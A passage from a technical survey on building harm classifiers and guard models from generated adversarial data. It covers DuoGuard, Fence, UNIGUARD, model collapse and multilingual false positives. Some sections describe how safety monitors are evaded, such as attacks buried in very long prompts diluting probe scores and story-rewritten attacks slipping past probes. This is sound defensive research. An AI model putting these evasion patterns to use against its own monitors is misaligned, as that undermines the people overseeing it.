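The formula explains why their generator learned to write prompts that didn't match their intended labels. Suppose the intended label is "harmful". A subtle harmful prompt to which the classifier gives a 20% probability of harm earns $r=1.6$. A request for a soup recipe to which it gives a 1% probability earns 4.6, even though the classifier is right that the request is harmless. Adv-RM uses a second reward model to indicate when a high-scoring answer is bad, but this reward had no equivalent check that a prompt matched its label.

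On ToxicChat, even the first round of reinforcement learning brought no gain over fine-tuning the generator on hard examples. With less constrained reinforcement learning methods, the generator soon collapsed into repeated phrases and strings of punctuation.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, start each generated text from a labelled example. Their system, DuoGuard, works in rounds:

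1. The generator rewrites a harmful or harmless example eight times in a chosen language. It gets different instructions for the two labels, to help it preserve the original one.
2. The classifier labels the rewrites, and those it gets wrong join the training data.
3. The generator trains with DPO to prefer rewrites that fooled the classifier over those that didn't.
4. The developers retrain the classifier from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

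Because the examples have both labels, the loop produces hard negatives as well as hard positives. Deng and colleagues describe it as a game:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim p_\phi}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\right]-\beta D_{KL}\left(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{ref}\right)$$

The generator $p_\phi$ is trained to raise the classifier's loss on rewrites $\tilde x$ with the label $y$, while the penalty keeps it close to its starting version $p_{ref}$. Against a fixed classifier, the best generator produces each rewrite with probability proportional to $p_{ref}(\tilde x)\,p_\theta(y|\tilde x)^{-1/\beta}$. For example, if two rewrites are equally likely under $p_{ref}$, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 10% for one and 90% for the other, then at $\beta=1$ the first becomes nine times as likely as the second.

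Deng and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing alone, and that the exact updates converge to it for a suitable $\beta$. The classifier may still miss harmful prompts, because the result covers only text that the starting generator was likely to write and assumes that every rewrite keeps its label. A rewrite that loses its harmful content would look like a success for the generator, as it did in the loop that Ilin and colleagues ran.

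The 0.5-billion-parameter DuoGuard classifier averaged an F1 of 74.9 on six English benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. More than half of that lead came from one benchmark, RTP-LX, where DuoGuard scored 91.7 and Llama Guard 3 scored 48.5. On XSTest, which includes many harmless prompts that look harmful, DuoGuard scored 82.3 and Llama Guard 3 scored 88.4.

The first round of generated data brought large gains in Spanish and German. English made up 81% of the original examples but only 13% of the generated ones. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from having more text in other languages, and the difficulty of the examples may have mattered less.

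### Judging whether text looks real

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes guards built for two financial applications at JPMorgan Chase. The company had plenty of harmless queries from real users but few examples of violations, so a language model wrote the violations, without a harm classifier to guide it. The guard could therefore learn to recognise machine-written text instead of violations, much as a reward model can learn to recognise a response's author.

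The method uses language models in three roles. A generator writes queries that violate a rule, based on a description of the rule and a sample of real queries. A discriminator receives one real query and one generated query, identifies which it judges to be real and explains why. An optimiser then rewrites the generator's instructions to remove the features that revealed which query was generated and keep those that made the two hard to tell apart.

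All the real queries were harmless and all the generated ones were violations, so the discriminator could have told them apart by judging harm. When Lakara and colleagues let the optimisation revise the discriminator's instructions too, the first revision included an instruction to look for harmful content. Feedback about harm would push the generator to write less harmful text and so produce mislabelled positives. They therefore kept the discriminator's instructions fixed and told it to judge only language patterns, coherence and similar features.

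They compared this process with a single pass through the generator by training a 1-billion-parameter guard model on each set of data. The tests contained only real queries labelled by people. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries.

| Guard | Macro F1, single pass | Macro F1, Fence | Accuracy, single pass | Accuracy, Fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (attempts to override the chatbot's instructions) | 0.86 | 0.92 | 92% | 95% |
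| Off-topic queries | 0.45 | 0.66 | 73% | 76% |

The tests had only 581 and 200 queries, so the accuracy gains amount to about 17 and 6 more queries classified correctly. The off-topic guard is still weak. Calling every query safe would give 77% accuracy, slightly better than the guard, which flagged slightly more harmless queries than violations.

Ilin and colleagues provide separate evidence that realism matters. They generated a million prompts, then used an embedding model to discard those that were unlike real prompts with the same label. The classifier's F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.55 to 0.77. Some of this gain may come from removing mislabelled prompts, which would also tend to differ from real prompts with their assigned label.

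Fence doesn't search for the guard's own mistakes, so the violations it produces are more realistic but may be easy to detect.

### The same harm in another format

A guard model can recognise a harmful request in a prompt and still miss the same harm in an agent's tool call. Dinan and colleagues found a similar weakness in their fourth round, when they moved from single messages to conversations. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of weakness by training a guard on several versions of the same case.

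They took examples from four public safety datasets and had a language model score each one for clarity and difficulty. They sampled 1,000 cases across the range of scores so that the training data included both clear and difficult cases. A language model rewrote the cases as conversations, records of a single agent's work and records of several agents working together. In one rewritten case, an agent that reviews the others' work ignores a privacy warning, and personal data is leaked. Of the agent records, 2,988 are safe and 2,998 are unsafe, so a classifier can't infer the label from the format.

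Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3Guard, a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, with three losses. The first is the ordinary classification loss. The second pulls together the model's internal representations of versions of the same case that share a label, and pushes them away from those of other cases and of versions with the opposite label. The third compares the model's confidence on one version with the average probability it gives the correct label on the other versions, and penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence.

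These are the F1 scores on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or rules:

| Benchmark | Original guard | New data, classification loss only | New data, all three losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agent records) | 9.8 | 46.7 | 66.4 |
| PolicyGuardBench (agent records with a stated policy) | 4.3 | 55.0 | 64.8 |
| DynaBench (interactions with a stated policy) | 56.7 | 65.5 | 74.9 |

On average, training on the new data with the ordinary loss raised F1 by 32 points, and the other two losses added 13. On eight tests of ordinary prompts and responses, F1 fell by an average of 0.35 points. Leaving the single-agent records out of training lowered the three benchmark scores by 1 to 4 points. The experiments varied the formats and the losses but kept the difficulty-based sampling, so the sampling's contribution is unknown.

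### Does the data help beyond its adversary?

Researchers disagree about whether training on one adversary's examples helps with text from anyone else. Vidgen and colleagues tested each classifier on the entries from all four rounds. About half of each test set came from annotators whose entries were not in the training data. These are macro F1 scores:

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
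|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets only | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Plus round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Training on round 1 data doubled the classifier's score on the round 1 test but did not improve its scores on rounds 3 and 4. Adding round 2 data raised those later scores by about 14 points, before the classifier had trained on any entries from rounds 3 or 4. Adding round 3 data helped little. In round 2, the annotators worked from a list of 22 known kinds of difficult case and made the label-reversing edits, so the improvement from that round may have come more from the variety of the data than from having an extra round.

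Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short test cases, rose from 60% to 95% over the four rounds. However, the list used in round 2 covered many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests for.

Adversarial data can also harm performance on ordinary text. After three rounds of adversarial training, Dinan and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 78.0 on the original Wikipedia comments, down from 83.4. A control classifier, trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages, had an F1 of 82.1. On a test containing ordinary offensive messages, the adversarially trained classifier scored 83.7 and the control 88.0.

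Adversarial data therefore seems most useful when it is varied and when real users will also try to evade the classifier. The classifier still needs a separate test on ordinary traffic, because its performance there could get worse even as the adversary succeeds less often.

### Why hard positives alone raise false alarms

The adversarial rounds that Dinan and colleagues ran made the classifier more likely to flag harmless text. On the Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. The classifier missed a quarter fewer offensive comments and flagged about two and a half times as many harmless ones. With the control messages, the number of harmless comments flagged rose by only about a quarter.

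Both training sets had nine harmless messages for every offensive one, but the harmless messages came from friendly conversations between strangers, and none were written to resemble an attack. The researchers also set each classifier's threshold using data like its own training messages, which may explain part of the difference.

When a classifier can't tell certain texts apart, cross-entropy training pushes the harm probability it gives them towards the share that are harmful in the training data. Suppose it can't tell sarcastic comments apart, and 5 of the 50 in the data are harmful, so the probability is 10%. If an adversary adds 100 harmful ones, 105 out of 150 are harmful and the probability rises to 70%. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier flags all 45 harmless comments, although real users' comments are no more likely to be harmful when they are sarcastic.

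Adding 100 harmless sarcastic comments would lower the predicted probability of harm to 42%, but the classifier would then miss all the harmful sarcastic comments. To reduce its loss further, it has to learn a feature other than sarcasm that separates the harmful comments from the harmless ones. Benign twins make such a feature easier to learn.

The HateCheck results fit this explanation. In the first round that Vidgen and colleagues ran, 65% of the entries were hateful and there were no label-reversing edits. A classifier trained on that round correctly labeled 91% of HateCheck's hateful cases but only 67% of its harmless ones. Later rounds had equal numbers of hateful and harmless entries, and half of the entries came from the edits. The final classifier correctly labeled 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones. The annotators' instructions also changed over these rounds,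 so the edits may not account for all of the improvement.

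## What self-generated examples leave out

Benign twins and hard positives can correct a classifier only on the kinds of text they include. A generator may never produce some kinds of text, and a selection rule may discard others. The generator, labeller and scorer may also all make the same mistake about an example, so no step in the loop exposes it.

### How a kind of case disappears

Suppose 5% of the real scam requests sent to a chatbot mention no bank, link or password. One reads, "Write a text from a daughter whose phone broke and who needs rent money today. I'm sending it to everyone on my list." If a language model asked to write scam requests mostly writes about banks, and only 0.1% of its requests leave out all three, a batch of 5,000 will contain about five such requests. To get 250, which is 5% of 5,000, the developers would have to generate 250,000.

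The developers keep only the requests that the classifier is unsure about, which are those it gives a harm probability between 20% and 80%. The classifier relies on words such as "bank" and "password", and the five harmful requests contain no such words, so it gives each one a probability of 1%. The selection rule therefore discards all five, even though the classifier is wrong about them.

Selecting by loss would find the five examples, because each has a loss of 4.6 under its correct label. But a rule that drops the highest-loss fifth as likely label errors, like the one Ilin and colleagues used, would probably remove them.

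If a language model also labels the requests, it may mistake these for ordinary family messages. Each then has a loss of 0.01, so selecting examples by uncertainty or loss would miss them. Any that reach the training data in some other way are mislabelled negatives that train the classifier to allow such requests.

Drawing more samples helps if the generator rarely produces a kind of example, but not if it never produces that kind or a later step removes it. Reward-model data has similar gaps because rejection sampling yields no pair for prompts where the policy always succeeds.

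### The missed cluster

Researchers studied this problem earlier in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label. Many of these programs select the examples closest to the current decision boundary. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, show how this can fail even with unlimited labels. In their example, the data lie in four groups along a line, and the classifier is a single cut-off that labels everything to its right positive.

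| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Negative |
| 2 | 5% | Positive |
| 3 | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive |
| 4 | 45% | Positive |

A random sample of ten examples has a 35% chance of coming entirely from the two large groups. The first cut-off then falls between them, in group 3, and every later question is about group 3. The program finds the exact dividing point within that group but never asks about group 2, all of which it mislabels, so its error settles at 5%. A cut-off to the left of group 2 would mislabel only half of group 3, an error of 2.5%.

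Mining by uncertainty has the same weakness because it selects examples near the decision boundary. The scam requests about a daughter's phone, like the examples in group 2, lie far from the boundary on the wrong side.

Dasgupta and Hsu's remedy is to sort the unlabelled data into a tree of clusters and label random examples from each cluster. Their algorithm splits clusters with mixed labels further and requests fewer labels from those that seem pure. They prove that if the data form a few nearly pure clusters, the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of clusters.

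Concentrating on the difficult clusters can still work less well than plain random sampling. Suppose two clusters are equally large, and the minority label makes up 5% of one and 50% of the other. The program requests ten times as many labels from the second cluster. Random sampling does better if a further split would separate the labels in the first cluster but no split can separate them in the second.

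Random sampling finds common kinds of cases with few examples. Sixty random examples have a 95% chance of including at least one from a group that makes up 5% of the data, while a group that makes up 0.1% requires 3,000 for the same chance. The examples have to come from real use, since clustering generated text can't reveal a kind of request that the generator never produces.

### More coverage, more mislabelled negatives

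Drawing more negatives covers more kinds of case, but it also brings in more that are really positives. Ash, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning*, analyse this trade-off for random negatives without labels. With $N$ equally common classes and $k$ negatives, the chance that at least one negative belongs to the positive's own class is

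$$\tau_k=1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^k$$

The same formula gives the chance that the negatives include any particular other class. With 100 classes, both chances are about 10% for 10 negatives, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. Random sampling therefore can't improve coverage without also drawing more mislabelled negatives.

Ash and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss of a classifier built on the learned representation. The bound multiplies the contrastive loss, less $\tau_k$, by

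$$\alpha(k,N)=\frac{2}{1-\tau_k}\cdot\frac{2(N-1)H_{N-1}}{k}$$

where $H_{N-1}$ is the sum $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{N-1}$. The division by $k$ reflects better coverage, and the division by $1-\tau_k$ reflects the cost of mislabelled negatives. The factor is smallest when $k$ is about equal to $N$. This is only a rough guide to the best number, because the contrastive loss also changes with $k$ and the true error may lie well below the bound.

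They tested the prediction on sentences from up to 3,029 Wikipedia articles, where the task was to identify which article each sentence came from. Accuracy rose steeply up to about 50 negatives, then declined slowly after the best number of negatives was passed. That best number increased with the number of articles. When they used the labels to exclude negatives from the same article, accuracy with 200 articles and 1,000 negatives rose by 1.5%, and most of the decline disappeared. Their image experiments did not show the same pattern.

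*Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?* (Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath, 2022) proves that in a simple setting the best representation does not get worse as negatives are added. The result concerns the ideal solution, so it doesn't rule out a decline in ordinary training. But together with the slow decline on Wikipedia, it suggests that having too few kinds of negative is usually the more serious problem. A reward model's developers can also avoid much of the trade-off by checking each negative with a verifier that is accurate on both new and familiar kinds of answer.

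### When models make the same mistakes

A second labeller catches the first one's errors only if it makes different ones. Suppose each labeller misses a share $p$ of harmful prompts, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$. The share that both miss is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two labellers each miss 10% of cases and their errors are independent, 1% of cases get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, 6.4% get past both, so the second labeller catches only about a third of what the first one missed.

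Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. There, sharing a developer was associated with 7 points more agreement and sharing an architecture with 8, so most of the excess over chance remained between models from different developers.

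Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after accounting for developer and architecture. Errors in the answer key may explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two good models that both choose the true answer are scored as making the same mistake.

The researchers also used models to judge other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer correct if they would have given it too. Such a judge would label errors it shares with the policy as chosen responses in a reward model's training data. SAVE's self-labelling is the extreme case, because the labeller and scorer are the same model.

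Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. That comparison probably overstates the difference, because the human figures come from other studies, whose questions may have been more predictable. When an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation between their errors.

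### What repeated rounds remove

Rare cases can become rarer if each generator is trained on the previous one's output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to this process, known as model collapse. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), it typically appears within a few rounds if developers add too little fresh real data.

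The outcome depends on whether the old data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories, had each model write a new set of stories, and trained the next model from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on unseen stories rose with each round. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. In a control, the researchers discarded the originals but generated enough stories to match the size of the growing dataset, and the error still rose, though more slowly. Keeping the originals mattered more than the amount of data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those originals, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed starting set, but not of human writing in particular.

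Keeping the originals was less effective for images of faces, where error continued to rise, though more slowly. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer included details such as glasses. Generated samples may also leave out a harm classifier's rare cases, which are more like these details than the major features.

Other papers disagree about how much real data is enough. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) cites evidence that even a small reserve of real data can stabilise training. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares are not enough and that more is needed than earlier work implied. Some of the disagreement may be about whether to measure stability or coverage.

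A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose a kind of case makes up 5% of real data, and each generator produces it half as often as it occurs in its training data. If a share $\alpha$ of each round's training data is fresh and real, the case's share $c$ changes as

$$c_{t+1}=0.05\,\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{c_t}{2}$$

The last row of the table is a variant in which developers keep everything and add as much generated text each round as there was original data.

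| Training data | Share after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly generated only | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 10% real, 90% generated | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 50% real, 50% generated | 3.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Originals plus everything generated since | 3.8% | 2.3% | Falls slowly towards 0% |

With 10% real data, the process is stable, but the case has less than a fifth of its true share. Keeping all the data preserves the original examples, but generated ones gradually outnumber them. This fits the warning in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) that accumulating generated data can produce a worse model than training on the real data alone.

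Selection can narrow the data further. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies training loops that keep the outputs a reward function scores highly. With one fixed reward, the generator tends to collapse onto a narrow set of outputs. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, using several different rewards can lead to a stable mixture of the outputs each reward favours. Any kind of example that every reward scores too low would still disappear.

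These results are about generators, but most of the loops described earlier train a scorer and keep its original human data. The risk is greater for a system such as DuoGuard, which also retrains its generator on successful rewrites.

### One label in one language

HaloGuard's developers extended an early version to other languages by translating the harmful prompts but not the harmless ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the classifier then flagged ordinary sentences, such as the Chinese for "the weather is nice today", as harmful with near certainty. The Chinese training examples were all harmful, so the classifier could predict the label from the script alone.

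The developers then translated each harmful prompt together with its benign twin, but the translation models refused some of the harmful ones, typically 5% to 20% in each language. At 20%, 1,000 pairs become 800 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. The models probably refused the most explicit requests most often, which would leave the worst kinds of harm with the fewest examples. One refusal in Swahili entered the data as a harmless prompt because the filter searched only for English phrases.

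A selection step could have removed nearly all the harmful examples in Amharic. A language model checked whether each translated harmful prompt had kept its meaning. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found to be accurate, so the developers turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

Translating both sides fixed only part of the problem. These are the smaller model's results in a multilingual test:

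| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | Harmful share of the group's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 45.4% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% | 26.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 25.4% |
| Arabic, Persian and Urdu | 22.9% | 2.0% | 27.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 30.1% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 28.7% |

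The report's text compares these rates with an English rate of 4.3%, but that figure comes from other benchmarks. On this test, the model flagged Chinese, Japanese and Korean prompts about as often as English ones, so the original shortcut seems largely gone there.

The developers attribute the errors in Indic and Southeast Asian languages mainly to thin coverage, including a shortage of harmful examples. The table doesn't support the shortage explanation. The Chinese, Japanese and Korean group has an even smaller share of harmful examples and far fewer false positives, and a shortage should make a classifier miss harmful prompts, not flag harmless ones. Poor translations and the underlying model's weaker knowledge of these languages are other possible causes. The model with five times as many parameters still flagged 60.7% of harmless Indic prompts.

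### Attacks in long inputs

Training data can also lack long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They tested these probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by placing a request before, after or among large amounts of public code.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
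|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe, using the highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

These failures occurred in experiments on candidate designs, not in a probe in use. Averaging explains the linear probe's result. Suppose an attack has 100 tokens that each score 5, and ordinary code scores −1 per token. The attack alone averages 5, but adding 900,000 tokens of code brings the average to almost exactly −1.

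An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but this helps less as the prompt gets longer. If each attack token gets 1,000 times the weight of a code token, the attack has 91% of the total weight in a prompt of 10,000 tokens. In the longer prompt it has only 10%, and the score is −0.4.

Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt is more likely to contain a suspicious-looking token. The last probe in the table caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe did well on both without being trained on any long prompts, so a better design can sometimes make up for missing data.

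### Why scores can hide the gap

A test set from the same generator has the same gaps as the training data. In the scam example, suppose the classifier misses every request about a daughter's phone and 2% of the others. Its false negative rate would be 2.1% on generated requests and 6.9% on real ones.

Scores on unseen examples from the same source can also be too high to be useful. Li and colleagues trained a scorer with 540 combinations of settings, and every version ordered at least 99.5% of unseen edited captions correctly. Choosing among them by their results on other data changed the benchmark score by only 0.03 points.

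An outside benchmark can also hide differences between scorers. Li and colleagues trained one scorer on obvious edits and another on subtle ones. The two tied on their development benchmark but were 6.4 points apart at judging made-up details. Even this more specific score was an unreliable guide to how well a scorer works in use. The scorer trained on obvious edits got 72.0% at judging made-up details, compared with 76.5% for the main 8-billion-parameter scorer. But when each chose among sixteen captions, the captions chosen by the scorer trained on obvious edits mentioned absent objects 3.8 points less often.

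Averages can hide a severe failure in one category. The attention probe that missed 88% of long attacks had a published overall error of 3.5%, close to the selected probe's 2.6%. HaloGuard's smaller model had an average F1 of 86.1 across languages, matching a competitor ten times its size, but it flagged two-thirds of the harmless prompts in one group.

That group may be a single language. Weighting each group's figure by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts, an outside benchmark covering 17 languages, gives exactly the model's published average false positive rate of 23.9%. The benchmark's only Indic language is Hindi and its only Southeast Asian language is Thai, so the two worst rows in the table probably cover only those two languages and not the other twelve in their groups. *HaloGuard 1.0* presents the group results as an internal evaluation and treats their agreement with PolyGuardPrompts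 as reassuring, but the two sets of results appear to be the same.

Splitting prompts at random between the training and test sets can also distort a score. If 97% of them go to training, nearly every test prompt has its twin there, usually along with translated or reworded copies of the test prompt. A classifier can score well by recognising the copies, which have the same label as the test prompt. But if it has memorised the topic from the twin, which has the opposite label, it may get the test prompt wrong and look worse than it is. Either way, the score doesn't measure how the classifier handles a new topic, so HaloGuard's developers kept each pair and its variants in one split.

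### Checks that find missing cases

Testing on text from another generator is the easiest check. The selected Gemini probe missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, 26% of attacks spread over a conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Testing on only one kind of attack could have produced any of these figures. The new generator should make measurably different mistakes from the old one, and a model from a different company may not.

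Real traffic is the best source for finding false positives, because most of it is harmless and a random sample needs little searching. Kramár and colleagues took ordinary test prompts from a different Google product than the training prompts, which also tests whether the result depends on one group of users.

Misses are much harder to find this way because they never appear among the prompts that the classifier flags, so a reviewer has to read random prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is a scam request and 5% of those are the kind that the classifier misses, the reviewer would have to read about 60,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing one such miss.

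Human testers can search directly for examples the model misses. They can also change the format, as Dinan and colleagues' workers did when they moved from single messages to conversations. But testers tend to try what they know, so a team that speaks only English will not find a problem with Hindi.

Li and colleagues recommend testing how well a reward model picks the best of the policy's own answers. The labels for that test should come from a check that the developers did not use in training.

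Results for each category show where a classifier fails, but only if each category has enough examples. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 60 examples could still have an error rate of nearly 5%, and one that makes none on ten could have a rate as high as 26%. The categories should also come from real use rather than the generator's instructions, because otherwise any kind of case the instructions omit will be missing from the results too. Seven African languages make up 8.4% of HaloGuard's training examples, but its table of results by language group has no row for them.
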